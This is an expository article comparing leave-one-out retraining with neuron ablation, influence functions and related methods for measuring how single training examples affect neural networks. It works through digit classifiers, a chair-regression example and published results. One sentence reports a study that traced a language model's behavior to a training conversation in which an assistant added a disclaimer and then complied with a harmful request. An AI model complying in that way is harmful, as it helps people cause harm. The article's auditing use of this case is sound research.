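# Leave-one-out retraining and neuron ablation as measures of what a single training example does to a model

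## Removing a training example and removing part of a network

Leave-one-out (LOO) retraining measures what a single example contributed to a neural network by training the network again without that example and seeing what changes. Ablation switches off part of a network that is already trained, usually a few of its artificial neurons, to see what the network does without them. Both methods compare a model with a counterfactual one, meaning the model as it would have been if one specified thing had been different. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces LOO retraining to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who wrote about "case deletion diagnostics" in 1982.

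Such a measurement can help explain a model's wrong answer. In *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) took photographs of birds that their classifier had labeled as airplanes and found that the training images with the most influence on the error were airplanes of similar shape, layout or color. The measurement can also help find bad labels, which occur even in carefully curated datasets. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave wrong labels to 10% of a standard set of small photographs, then counted how many neurons they had to switch off before the network changed its answer on a given image. Mislabeled images needed fewer, and using the count to pick out the mislabeled image from a random pair of one mislabeled and one clean image would succeed about 89% of the time. An older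 method based on how quickly networks forget an image reached 93%. Kobayashi and colleagues also deleted the 1% of film reviews that their estimates marked as most harmful. A model retrained on the rest judged reviews of electronics with 78.3% accuracy instead of 77.0%, a small gain measured over four runs.

Deletion also matters for privacy. If someone withdraws a photograph from a training set, the model trained without it is the obvious standard for what should remain, and researchers in "machine unlearning" look for ways to get there with less computation. Tracing behavior to training examples is also useful to auditors. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, traced a language model's behavior on many sensitive questions to one training conversation in which the assistant added a disclaimer and then complied with a harmful request. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning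 Is Distributed* (2026) includes pricing data among the uses, while *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) treats learning why an example mattered as the distinctive benefit. Most of this work relies on estimates of influence because retraining for every example takes so much computation, so it matters whether a faster method such as ablation agrees with actual retraining.

### A network that reads digits

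*Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, describes a small network that sorts images of handwritten digits. Its training set, the examples it learns from, holds 50,000 images from MNIST, a public set of scanned digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels and has a label giving the correct digit. Suppose that one of the 4s is mislabeled as a 9.

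The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, a middle layer of 30 neurons, and ten output neurons, one per digit. Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes on to the next layer. The output neuron with the highest activation gives the answer. Everything the network learns is in its 23,820 weights and 40 constants.

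Larger image classifiers are often convolutional. Such a network slides a small set of weights across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The resulting grid of activations is called a channel. Maini and colleagues switch each channel on or off as a single unit and, for simplicity, call it a "neuron" too.

The loss measures how far the network's output is from the label. In the textbook's version, each of the ten output activations has a target, 1 for the labeled digit and 0 for the rest, and the loss on one image is half the sum of the squared differences from these targets. At each training step, the program takes a batch of ten images, calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter their average loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. One pass through the training set takes 5,000 steps, and the textbook's program makes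 30 passes.

The mislabeled 4 therefore takes part in only 30 of 150,000 steps, each time alongside nine other images. Subtracting those 30 steps at the end would not undo its effect, because each step starts from the weights left by the previous one. A change during the first pass alters every later step, if only slightly.

Training also depends heavily on chance. The program sets the starting weights at random and shuffles the images before each pass. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Many different settings of the weights work about equally well for reading digits, and a run that starts from different weights, or sees the images in a different order, generally ends at a different setting. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* says to expect somewhat different results from the printed ones, which are the best of three runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025),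 changing only the starting weights, or only the data order, produced nearly as much spread in the final loss as changing both. Even runs with the same seed can differ slightly, because processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, the differences between runs came from the random draws, not from this rounding.

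*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. The training set determines the distribution, and the seed determines which model is drawn. On this view, training on the 50,000 images does not define a single network, and neither does training without the bad 4.

### Training again without the digit

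For the mislabeled 4, leave-one-out retraining goes as follows.

1. Train the network on all 50,000 images and record its loss on some chosen image.
2. Take the mislabeled 4 out of the training set.
3. Train a new network from the beginning on the remaining 49,999 images, with the same settings.
4. Record the new network's loss on the chosen image, and subtract the old loss from it.

The difference is the LOO effect of the removed example on the chosen image. If $D$ is the training set, $z$ the removed example, $x$ the chosen image, $\theta_D$ the weights that training on $D$ produces, and $L$ the loss, then

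$$\text{LOO}(z, x) = L(x;\ \theta_{D \setminus z}) - L(x;\ \theta_D).$$

A positive value means that removing the example raised the loss on that image, so the example had been helping, while a negative value means it had been hurting. The sign convention varies between papers, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues subtract in the opposite order.

If the new run in step 3 uses a new seed, the two networks would differ even with identical data, so the subtraction mixes the effect of the digit with random variation between seeds. Plots in *f-INE* (2025) show influence scores changing from seed to seed. One precaution is to give both runs the same starting weights and the same order of images. Removing the digit then reduces its batch from ten images to nine and leaves every other batch unchanged. If the program instead moved each later image up one place, every later batch in that pass would contain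 different images, and the comparison would no longer isolate one example. The other precaution is to repeat the whole comparison over many seeds and average the results.

Li and colleagues took both precautions in an experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using passages of text instead of digits. They picked 50 training passages at random and 50 seeds. For each seed, they trained one model on all the data and 50 more that each lacked one of the chosen passages. Measuring the effects of 50 passages therefore took 2,550 training runs. Within a seed, the models shared their starting weights and data order, and the batch that lost a passage shrank from eight to seven. The researchers then measured the change in loss on 487 other passages and averaged it over the seeds.

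Warm-start retraining, which takes less compute, continues training from the finished weights with the example left out. Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, point out that for some simple models, whose loss has a single lowest point, this reaches the same weights as retraining from scratch. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. A network that has already learned the wrong label for the 4 may keep much of what it learned, and if the original training stopped early, the extra steps change the weights even if no example was removed. "LOO effect" without qualification refers to retraining from scratch.

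The LOO effect depends greatly on which image is chosen in step 1. That image can be the removed digit itself. Suppose the network trained with the bad label gives the image an activation of 0.8 for "9" and 0.2 for "4", with the other outputs at zero. Measured against the label 9, its loss is 0.04. A network trained without the image classifies it as an ordinary 4, with 0.1 for "9" and 0.9 for "4", for a loss of 0.81. The LOO effect is 0.77, which is large because nothing else in the training set would lead a network to call this image a 9. (These figures are invented, but the behavior is real. When Maini and colleagues put random wrong labels on 10% of the MNIST digits, their network learned every one of them.) Hammoudeh and Lowd define memorization this way, as the influence of an example on itself. A closely related quantity, the memorization score, uses the model's answers instead of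 its losses. It measures how much more often a model gives an example its training label when that example was in the training set than when it was not.

One can also measure the effect on a different image, such as a correctly labeled 4 in similar handwriting. The bad example may have pulled the network slightly toward "9" here too, with activations of 0.3 for "9" and 0.7 for "4". After the removal, these might become 0.1 and 0.9. The loss would then fall from 0.09 to 0.01, an effect of −0.08. On a picture of a 0, the effect would probably be close to zero. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, leaving out one example seldom changes a model's overall behavior much, and the examples that matter most for a given test image are likely to look like it. An example can thus have a large effect on the model's output for that example and hardly any on its output for other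 images, so a figure for "the influence of the mislabeled 4" means little unless one knows which image it was measured on.

### Switching off part of the finished network

Ablation needs no second training run. We feed the chosen image to the trained digit network and record the loss. Then, without changing the weights, we feed it the same image again with the activations of certain neurons set to zero, so that later neurons receive nothing from them. We record the new loss and take the difference between the two. In a convolutional network, the unit switched off is usually a whole channel, and in an ensemble, a group of networks that produce a joint output, it can be an entire member.

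Ablation also has another meaning in machine learning. In Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, it means removing a feature or component and then retraining the model without it. If a classifier built on ten features has 88% precision, and one retrained on nine of them has 55%, the missing feature was probably important. An experimenter who zeroes neurons in a trained network doesn't retrain it, so the remaining neurons can't adjust to compensate.

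Suppose now that zeroing the seventeenth neuron in the middle layer raises the loss on the mislabeled 4 from 0.04 to 0.70. This increase is close to the LOO effect of 0.77, but it doesn't show that the neuron holds what the network learned from the bad example. Thousands of other images also helped to set that neuron's weights, and the network may need it to recognize every 9. Retraining measures the example's effect directly because the experimenter removes only the mislabeled 4. Ablation removes part of the network, so it can measure an example's effect only if a rule links examples to parts.

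Researchers have used three kinds of rule:

- Search after training: Maini and colleagues find the neuron that matters most to the network's answer on one example while mattering little to other examples, set it to zero, and repeat until the answer changes.
- Masks fixed before training: Kobayashi and colleagues give each example its own random mask, a list of which units are on and which are off, so that training on the example updates one half of the masked layers and the other half can later stand in for a network that never had it.
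- Separate training sets: in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), each member of an ensemble trains on its own selection of the data, and switching off every member that had a given source leaves only members that never did.

The search can run on a network that someone else trained in the ordinary way, but nothing in that training ensures that the mislabeled 4 is stored separately from other examples. With masks or separate training sets, the experimenter decides which parts of the network each example can affect, but has to build and train the network differently from the start.

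Any of these rules can leave some of the example's influence in the parts that stay on, which is called leakage. A rule can also cause collateral damage by switching off parts that also hold what the network learned from other examples. In the digit network, leakage would mean that the network still tends to call the bad 4 a 9, and collateral damage would mean new mistakes on digits that had nothing wrong with them.

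## Why the two measurements answer different questions

Leakage and collateral damage both make an ablation differ from a retraining run, and it is easier to see how once the two measurements share one notation. Let $T(D, s)$ be the model that a training procedure $T$ produces from the training set $D$ with the seed $s$. With $z$ for the removed example, $x$ for the chosen input and $L$ for the loss, as before, the LOO effect is

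$$\text{LOO}(z, x) = L(x;\ T(D \setminus z,\ s)) - L(x;\ T(D, s)).$$

For ablation, let $m$ be a mask, and let $T(D, s)[m]$ be the trained model after the experimenter zeroes the units that are off in $m$. The ablation effect is

$$\text{Abl}(m, x) = L(x;\ T(D, s)[m]) - L(x;\ T(D, s)).$$

Both formulas subtract the loss of the intact model, so the two effects are equal exactly when the retrained model and the ablated model have the same loss on $x$. But the ablation formula does not contain $z$, so the example can enter only through the rule that links examples to parts, which here gives each example a mask $m(z)$.

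A training example affects the output through a chain of causes. The data and the seed determine each training step, the steps determine the weights, the weights and the input determine the activations, and the activations determine the output. Leave-one-out retraining alters the start of this chain, so everything after it can change. Zeroing a neuron alters the chain near its end, so only the later activations and the output can change.

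### Four chairs and a straight line

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, give an example small enough to work by hand. A second-hand store has four chairs, which weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm tall. The straight line that best predicts height from weight (by least squares) is

$$\text{height} = 44.3 + 5.09 \times \text{weight},$$

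and it gives a 10 kg chair a height of 95.2 cm. Without the small chair, the other three lie exactly on the line height = 10 × weight, and the prediction becomes 100 cm. The LOO effect of the small chair on this prediction is therefore 4.8 cm.

The line has only two parts to switch off, its slope and its intercept. Setting the slope to zero gives a prediction of 44.3 cm, and setting the intercept to zero gives 50.9 cm. Neither is close to 100, and neither parameter belongs to the small chair, because both depend on all four chairs. Removing the 8.5 kg chair instead of the small one would raise the prediction by 1.2 cm, removing the 9 kg chair would raise it by 0.1 cm, and removing the 9.5 kg chair would lower it by 1.7 cm. However the two parameters are matched to the four chairs, switching them off cannot reproduce these four effects.

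The line through the other three chairs has an intercept of exactly zero, so zeroing the intercept gives it the same value as refitting would. The prediction is still 49 cm too low because refitting also raises the slope from 5.09 to 10, while ablation leaves it unchanged.

The result of an ablation also depends on how one writes the model. The same line can be written as height = 82.5 + 5.09 × (weight − 7.5), where 82.5 cm and 7.5 kg are the averages for the four chairs. The two formulas make identical predictions before ablation, but setting the slope to zero now gives 82.5 cm instead of 44.3 cm. Refitting without the small chair gives 100 cm with either formula. Similarly, replacing a neuron's activation with its average generally measures a different effect from replacing it with zero.

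### Duplicates, backups and shared neurons

Suppose the store adds a second small chair, also 3 kg and 60 cm. The prediction for the 10 kg chair is still 95.2 cm. Removing one of the small chairs now changes it by only 0.03 cm, because the other keeps the fitted line almost unchanged. Removing both changes it by 4.8 cm, about 70 times the sum of their separate effects. Zeroing the intercept still lowers the prediction by more than 44 cm. Similarly, if the digit network's training set contains two copies of the mislabeled 4 and one neuron learned from both, the LOO effect of either copy can be close to zero even though zeroing the neuron has a large effect.

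K and Søgaard draw a similar case, in which two neighboring training points support the boundary between two classes. Removing one hardly moves the boundary but removing both moves it completely, so they consider it misleading to call the points uninfluential. *Integrated Influence* (2025) makes the more general objection that leaving out one example removes only the information unique to it, while whatever it shares with other examples stays in the training set. Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants to know. If someone withdraws one of two identical photographs, the remaining model should be one trained on the other copy, so an effect near zero is correct, but it doesn't show that the photograph taught the model nothing.

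A network can also store what it learned from an example redundantly, in more than one neuron. To use invented numbers again, suppose two middle-layer neurons respond to the mislabeled 4, and each adds 6 to the total arriving at the output neuron for "9", while everything else contributes −3. If the output neuron applies the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$, the total of 9 gives an activation of 0.9999. Turning one neuron off lowers the total to 3 and the activation to 0.95, and turning both off lowers them to −3 and 0.05. Counting only this output, the loss on the label "9" rises from almost zero to 0.001 with one neuron off and to 0.45 with both off. If training without the image would have left both neurons inactive on it and changed nothing else, the LOO effect is also 0.45. An experimenter who ablates neurons one at a time would find almost no effect. Testing every pair in a layer of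 30 neurons takes 435 ablations, and testing every possible mask takes more than a billion.

The methods can also disagree when several examples depend on the same neuron. Zeroing the digit network's seventeenth neuron affected the mislabeled 4 about as much as leaving it out of training did. If the network also uses that neuron for every genuine 9, zeroing it raises the loss on thousands of correctly labeled images, whereas retraining without the mislabeled 4 would barely change that loss. Agreement on the removed example is therefore weak evidence that an ablated model resembles a retrained one, and a test of the resemblance has to include other inputs.

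### When an ablated model can stand in for a retrained one

For the two effects to agree on every input, $T(D, s)[m(z)]$ has to behave like $T(D \setminus z,\ s)$. That gives three conditions.

- **No leakage.** The parts left on must not depend on $z$. If a different example had stood in its place, the ablated model would have come out the same. The digit network with two redundant neurons fails this condition when only one of them is off.
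- **No collateral damage.** The ablated model must keep what the other examples taught. A neuron that serves every 9 fails it. So does the neuron that learned from two copies of the bad 4, because zeroing it also removes what the second copy taught.
- **Same result as retraining.** The parts left on must do what the training procedure would have produced from the remaining data. The chair line without its intercept fails because its slope is still 5.09.

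Strictly speaking, a model that meets the last condition also meets the other two, but a model can meet those two without meeting the last. For example, a procedure could train two networks, one on all the data and one on everything except $z$, and average their outputs. Switching off the network trained on $z$ leaves the one trained on everything else, so there is no leakage and no other example is lost. But running the same procedure without $z$ would produce an average of two networks, which generally predicts a little differently from a single network.

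Separating the conditions also makes them easier to test. An experimenter can check for collateral damage by measuring the ablated model on other examples, and for leakage by replacing $z$ with something else and training again. Only a comparison with retrained models can establish that ablation gives the same result as training without $z$. The retraining must use the same procedure that produced the original network. If that procedure used special masks, the ablated network can at best match a masked network trained without $z$, which may differ from an ordinary one. The seed also matters, so the comparison can require a match for each seed, or only that ablated and retrained models have the same distribution over many seeds. Methods that fix the masks or divide the data before training are attempts to meet these conditions by design.

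### Different counterfactuals without any ablation

Two methods can give different answers to "what if the model had never had this example?" even when neither involves ablating neurons. The best-studied case is the influence function, a formula from statistics that estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* and presented it as an answer to exactly that question.

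The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the average loss, where the pulls of all $n$ examples on the weights cancel. Without $z$, its share of the pull is missing and the weights shift. They shift little in directions where the average loss rises steeply and further where it is flat. Let $\nabla L$ be the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes with each weight, and let $H$ be the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the average loss. At the trained weights $\theta$, the estimate is

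$$\text{LOO}(z, x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(x; \theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z; \theta).$$

The influence function extrapolates from the effect of slightly reducing the importance of $z$ to the effect of removing it, which can go wrong even for a straight line. The line fitted to the four chairs passes within half a centimeter of the small chair, so making that chair count a little less hardly moves the line. If the small chair counts half as much as the others, the prediction for the 10 kg chair rises by 0.06 cm, and if it counts a tenth as much, by 0.5 cm. Removing it entirely raises the prediction by 4.8 cm, while the influence function estimates 0.07 cm.

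One chair in four is an extreme case. Koh and Liang trained logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single lowest point, on 55,000 MNIST digits and found that predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also tested a small convolutional network and reported a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 training images with the highest estimated influence, but for that test they used warm-start retraining, training for 30,000 more steps after removing each image.

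Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined how much that choice matters. For logistic regression, influence functions correlated with LOO retraining at 0.999. For a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers like the digit network, the correlation was 0.032. For the same kind of network, the same estimates correlated at 0.974 with a different target, which stays close to the trained model. They concluded that influence functions accurately approximate a different quantity from the one people had assumed.

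#### Starting from the finished weights

The two measurements differ partly because of the starting point. For example, a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, predicts $au + bv$ for an input $(u, v)$. It trains on the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0), both with target 2. Starting from $a = b = 0$, gradient descent with small steps reaches the only setting that fits both examples, $a = 2$ and $b = 0$.

Now leave out the example with input (1, 0). Retraining from zero raises both weights equally, because the remaining input treats them alike, and ends at $a = b = 1$. The prediction for (1, 0) is then 1 instead of 2. Warm-start retraining begins at $a = 2$, $b = 0$, where the remaining example already has zero loss. The weights never move, and the prediction stays at 2. By one measure the example had a large effect, and by the other it had none. (Ablation does not recover the from-scratch answer either: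 zeroing $a$ gives a prediction of 0, and zeroing $b$ gives 2.)

Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Bae and colleagues point out that for bowl-shaped losses like the one in this example, training ends at the minimum nearest to its starting point. A warm start therefore tends to preserve what the model learned from $z$ unless the other examples contradict it.

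Early stopping widens the gap, because warm-start retraining then also continues the model's unfinished training. Bae and colleagues illustrate this with a partly trained classifier. The influence estimate shifts the boundary between the classes only near the removed point, while warm-start retraining shifts it everywhere, mainly because the model fits the remaining points better. They regard this better fit as a nuisance because it comes from the extra training, not the removal.

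#### A target that stays near the trained model

Their alternative target is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It starts from the finished weights $\theta_s$ and looks for new weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta_s, x_i)\big)\; -\; \frac{1}{N} L(z; \theta)\; +\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta_s \rVert^2.$$

Here $f$ is the network's output, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D_i$ measures how far the output on training example $i$ has moved from the finished network's output. The sum keeps predictions on the training set near their old values. The middle term favors a higher loss on $z$, and the final term keeps the weights from moving far, with $\lambda$ setting how strongly. In effect, the finished network's own predictions replace the original training labels, so longer training brings no improvement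 by itself, and only the middle term drives the network to change. For the mislabeled 4, this produces a network that has moved slightly away from the label "9", which is different from a network that never saw the image.

To compare the targets, the researchers trained each network once on all its data and then repeated the training 20 times, each time without a different random example. For five kinds of network, trained on a tenth of MNIST, the correlations between influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss were:

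| Network | Retraining from scratch | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, chance alone can produce moderate correlations of either sign, so the differences between the two retraining columns mean little. The correlations in the PBRF column are harder to attribute to chance, although agreement on the ranking of examples was less uniform. For LeNet, the rank correlation was only 0.52.

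Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as an alternative standard for judging influence estimates, since it can still identify mislabeled or influential examples. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, object that the PBRF's unusual objective is tailored to resemble influence functions. Influence functions therefore agree with the PBRF partly by construction. This agreement is evidence that the influence formula does what its mathematics implies, but not that the PBRF is what a user wants to know.

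Noise may also explain the poor match with retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, and estimated leave-one-out effects by tracking how a slight change in one example's importance altered every later training step. The correlation between these predictions and individual retrained models was near zero. It approached 0.9 as they averaged over more seeds, into the hundreds, and they conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy".

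Both explanations can be right. Deleting one example has a tiny effect compared with the variation between seeds, so a test that averages over too few seeds will make even a good estimate look bad. But warm-start retraining and retraining from scratch also disagree completely in the two-weight model, which has no randomness. That disagreement comes from their different definitions, so averaging over more seeds would not remove it.

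### A training procedure or one finished model

Two questions underlie these disputes. One is how a training procedure responds to an example, that is, how models trained without the example would differ on average from models trained with it. The other is about one finished model, such as a deployed network that has just made a mistake.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, state the difference in terms of prediction error. When a method predicts the loss of a model trained on an altered dataset, its expected squared error is the squared distance between the prediction and the average loss over seeds, plus the variance of the loss between seeds. A better method can reduce only the first part, because the data do not cause the variation between seeds and so cannot be used to predict it. Most attribution methods therefore describe the average behavior of a training procedure.

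Someone choosing data for the next model needs the average, because the next run will have a new seed. K and Søgaard argue that anyone removing harmful examples to correct an unwanted bias also needs expected influence over many possible models, because an example that harmed one model may not harm the next. Deletion requests also concern what training would have produced without the example, and an ablated network can substitute for that result only if it satisfies the three conditions above.

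However, an average over seeds can mislead someone investigating a particular model. Suppose the mislabeled 4 causes a certain error in one digit network out of ten. Its average effect on that error is small, but the bad label is still the cause in the one network that makes the error.

Ilyas and Engstrom make the question about one model answerable by fixing every random choice, so that any difference between two runs comes from the data. They work backward through the whole training run to compute how the finished model's output changes with the importance of each training example. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they left out random groups of 1% of the training images. Their predictions of the resulting losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. The predictions were less accurate when they left out larger shares, and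 the method works only if small changes in an example's importance have smooth effects, which many standard training recipes do not guarantee. The experiment does not directly test single deletions, but it shows that much of the apparent unpredictability disappears once the seed is fixed. A perfect method of this kind would also answer the question about the procedure, because one could average its results over seeds. Knowing only that average would not reveal what happened in one run.

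*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that two identical examples can have different effects if the model sees them at different stages of training. In a fixed run, an example's effect therefore depends on both its content and the step at which it appears. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) addresses systems whose behavior influences the data they learn from next. Removing an example from such a system's training would also change the later data, so repeating the run with all other examples unchanged leaves out part of the effect.

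All of this requires the training program and its data order. Someone who downloads a published model usually has neither. Wei and colleagues call this the final-model-only setting. They argue that one can find an example's contribution to the model with the training procedure, but only the model's sensitivity to the example with just the finished weights and the training data. They propose a refined form of warm-start retraining as the ideal measurement. One trains the model further from the finished weights twice, once on all the data and once without $z$. One then subtracts the first result from the second to cancel the effect of longer training, and averages the difference over many random orderings of the data.

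Sensitivity can differ greatly from contribution. In the two-weight model, the example moved the prediction from 1 to 2 when the model first learned it, but the sensitivity is zero because further training changes nothing with or without the example. Sensitivity is also hard to approximate. Wei and colleagues averaged the results of further training over 100 seeds and compared them with eight faster gradient-based methods. The match was sometimes good for small networks trained on tables of numbers, but much weaker for a photograph classifier and a text classifier.

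Ablation can also start from a finished model alone, but it measures how much an output relies on a part of the network. This reliance is unusually easy to measure in the language models of *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Just before predicting the next word, the model adds up contributions from a few "prototypes", components that training ties to groups of similar passages, plus a remainder they don't explain. Switching off one prototype while holding the remainder fixed subtracts exactly its contribution from the word scores. Engineers who want to suppress a behavior in a deployed model need to know this effect, whether or not retraining would produce the same one. It is not the LOO effect of the passages tied to the prototype, because those passages also helped train the earlier layers, which determine which prototypes become active. Switching off the prototype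 leaves those layers in place.

The same estimation methods can still do well on both questions. Li and colleagues scored several methods on GPT-2 small in two ways. For one score, they trained models on 100 random halves of the data and checked how well each method predicted the losses. For the other, they trained the finished model for one more step on the passages that a method ranked as most influential, then measured how much more probable the target text became. Methods that did well on one score generally did well on the other. The largest exception was a method that compares internal representations instead of gradients. Both scores depend on groups of passages, so they don't show whether a method that does well on them can also predict the effect of removing a single passage.

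## Retraining experiments: the size and repeatability of one example's effect

Researchers can use leave-one-out retraining to check other methods only if repeated measurements of the same effect roughly agree. K and Søgaard tested this in 2021. They took 1,000 training images and 200 test images of zeros and ones from MNIST, trained a simple convolutional network to tell the digits apart, and measured the effect of every training image on every test image. Then they changed one random choice and measured all the effects again.

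### The same measurement with a new seed

Each test image has a list of 1,000 LOO effects, one per training image. When K and Søgaard changed only the starting weights, the old and new lists had an average correlation of 0.043. They also compared the top tenth of each list, because people mostly want to know which examples matter most. The top tenths had 18.8% of their images in common, while two unrelated lists would share 10% by chance.

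Changing the order of the training images instead gave a correlation of 0.112, and changing the batch size gave 0.147. A second task was to tell handwritten As from Bs, with about 800 training images. On this task, none of the changes gave a correlation above 0.02, and the top tenths overlapped by 10% to 13%. The networks classified at least 95% of the images correctly, so failed training does not explain the disagreement. The networks trained with and without an image also started from the same weights within each measurement.

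K and Søgaard then averaged the effects over 20 networks with different starting weights and data orders and compared the result with the average over 20 other networks.

| | Digits, single networks | Digits, averages of 20 | Letters, single networks | Letters, averages of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correlation | 0.238 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Rank correlation | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.001 | −0.009 |
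| Overlap of top tenths | 17.5% | 25.8% | 10.3% | 9.8% |

Averaging helped with the digits but not the letters, and even for the digits the rank correlation stayed low. A few very large values can dominate an ordinary correlation but not a rank correlation, which gives every image the same weight. The gap between the ordinary correlation (0.595) and the rank correlation (0.130) therefore suggests that a handful of digits had large, repeatable effects and that the other effects were too small to rank reliably. The ordinary correlation's sensitivity to a few images may also explain why single networks correlated at 0.238 here but only 0.043 in the earlier comparison.

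### Which effects stand out from the noise

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) examined pairs of a training image and a test image to find those where the training image's effect on the test image stands out from the variation between runs. Their training sets had only 150 MNIST images of three digits and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, so they could retrain without each image in turn and examine all 135,000 MNIST pairs and all 250,000 CIFAR-10 pairs.

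For every training set, they trained the network with 10 random seeds and saved it after each of the last five passes through the data. This gave each comparison 50 samples of the model trained with the image and 50 trained without it. To remove an image, they set its weight in the loss to zero, which left the other images in their usual batches.

They then applied a t-test, which divides the average change in loss by an estimate of how much that average would vary by chance. The resulting p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an average at least this far from zero if the image had no effect. By convention, researchers treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. For a small convolutional network, the p-values averaged over all pairs were:

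| Training images | Different starting weights | Different batches |
|---|---:|---:|
| 150 from MNIST | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| 500 from CIFAR-10 | 0.692 | 0.487 or 0.623 |

(The paper gives both figures for the last case.)

On MNIST, most effects were repeatable as long as the starting weights stayed the same, so the starting weights contributed more noise than the batches did. On CIFAR-10, noise dominated whether or not the starting weights stayed the same. That network generalized poorly, classifying 99% of its training images correctly but only about 38% of the test images. The size of the training set made no consistent difference. With different starting weights, the average p-value on MNIST was 0.058 for 30 training images, 0.714 for 90 and 0.331 for 150. The average was 0.761 for 1,000 pairs sampled from a network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images.

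If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would produce p-values that average 0.5. The averages of 0.69 and 0.76 suggest that the test overstated the noise, so they do not show that the images had no effect. The test may have overstated it because its variance formula compares every model trained with the image to every model trained without it, including models with different seeds. Comparing only models with the same seed would cancel some of the variation between seeds.

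Pairs also vary widely around these averages. In every experiment with convolutional networks, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with low p-values, and they found more when the training set was small and the starting weights were fixed. With a vision transformer, a larger image model that they adapted from a pretrained one, they found almost none. They advise trusting attribution only for stable pairs. However, a calibrated test on 250,000 pairs would give about 12,500 of them p-values below 0.05 by chance, so a pair selected this way needs to be confirmed with fresh seeds.

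A score can also be repeatable but wrong. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same test on faster methods that estimate the LOO effect from gradients. One method, which compares only the directions of two gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003 on MNIST, compared with 0.331 for retraining itself. They regard this as overconfidence, because the method gave almost the same answer every time for effects that varied from run to run.

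### Comparing thousands of models trained on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, had already found a way to average over thousands of models without retraining separately for each example. They wanted the memorization score of every training image, which they define as

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training on } D] - \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training on } D \setminus i].$$

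Here $h(x_i)$ is the network's answer for image $i$, $y_i$ is the image's training label, and the probabilities are over seeds. Direct measurement on 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Their estimator makes each model serve for every image at once:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set.
2. Train a network from scratch on that subset, with fresh random choices.
3. Repeat until there are 4,000 networks. (Feldman and Zhang trained this many for MNIST and for CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes.)
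4. For each training image, separate the roughly 2,800 networks that had it from the roughly 1,200 that did not.
5. Calculate how often each group gives the image its training label. The difference is the estimated memorization score.
6. For any test image, calculate how often each group classifies it correctly. The difference is the subsampled influence of the training image on the test image.

The two groups of networks also differ in their other training images, but only by chance, so those differences tend to cancel. If $p$ is the smaller of the fraction of images kept and the fraction left out, and $t$ is the number of networks, Feldman and Zhang prove that the average squared error is at most

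$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $t = 4{,}000$, the typical error on a scale from −1 to 1 is at most about 0.035. The estimates are accurate enough to find large effects but not to rank thousands of tiny ones.

The researchers therefore looked for large effects. They kept pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100 and 35 in MNIST. When the effect was above 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs.

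To test repeatability, they ran the CIFAR-100 selection twice, with 2,000 networks each time. The runs found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list also appeared in the other. CIFAR-100 has five million same-class pairs, so two random lists of this length would share almost no pairs. But this test is easier than ranking all 1,000 of K and Søgaard's digits, because it covers only pairs with unusually large effects.

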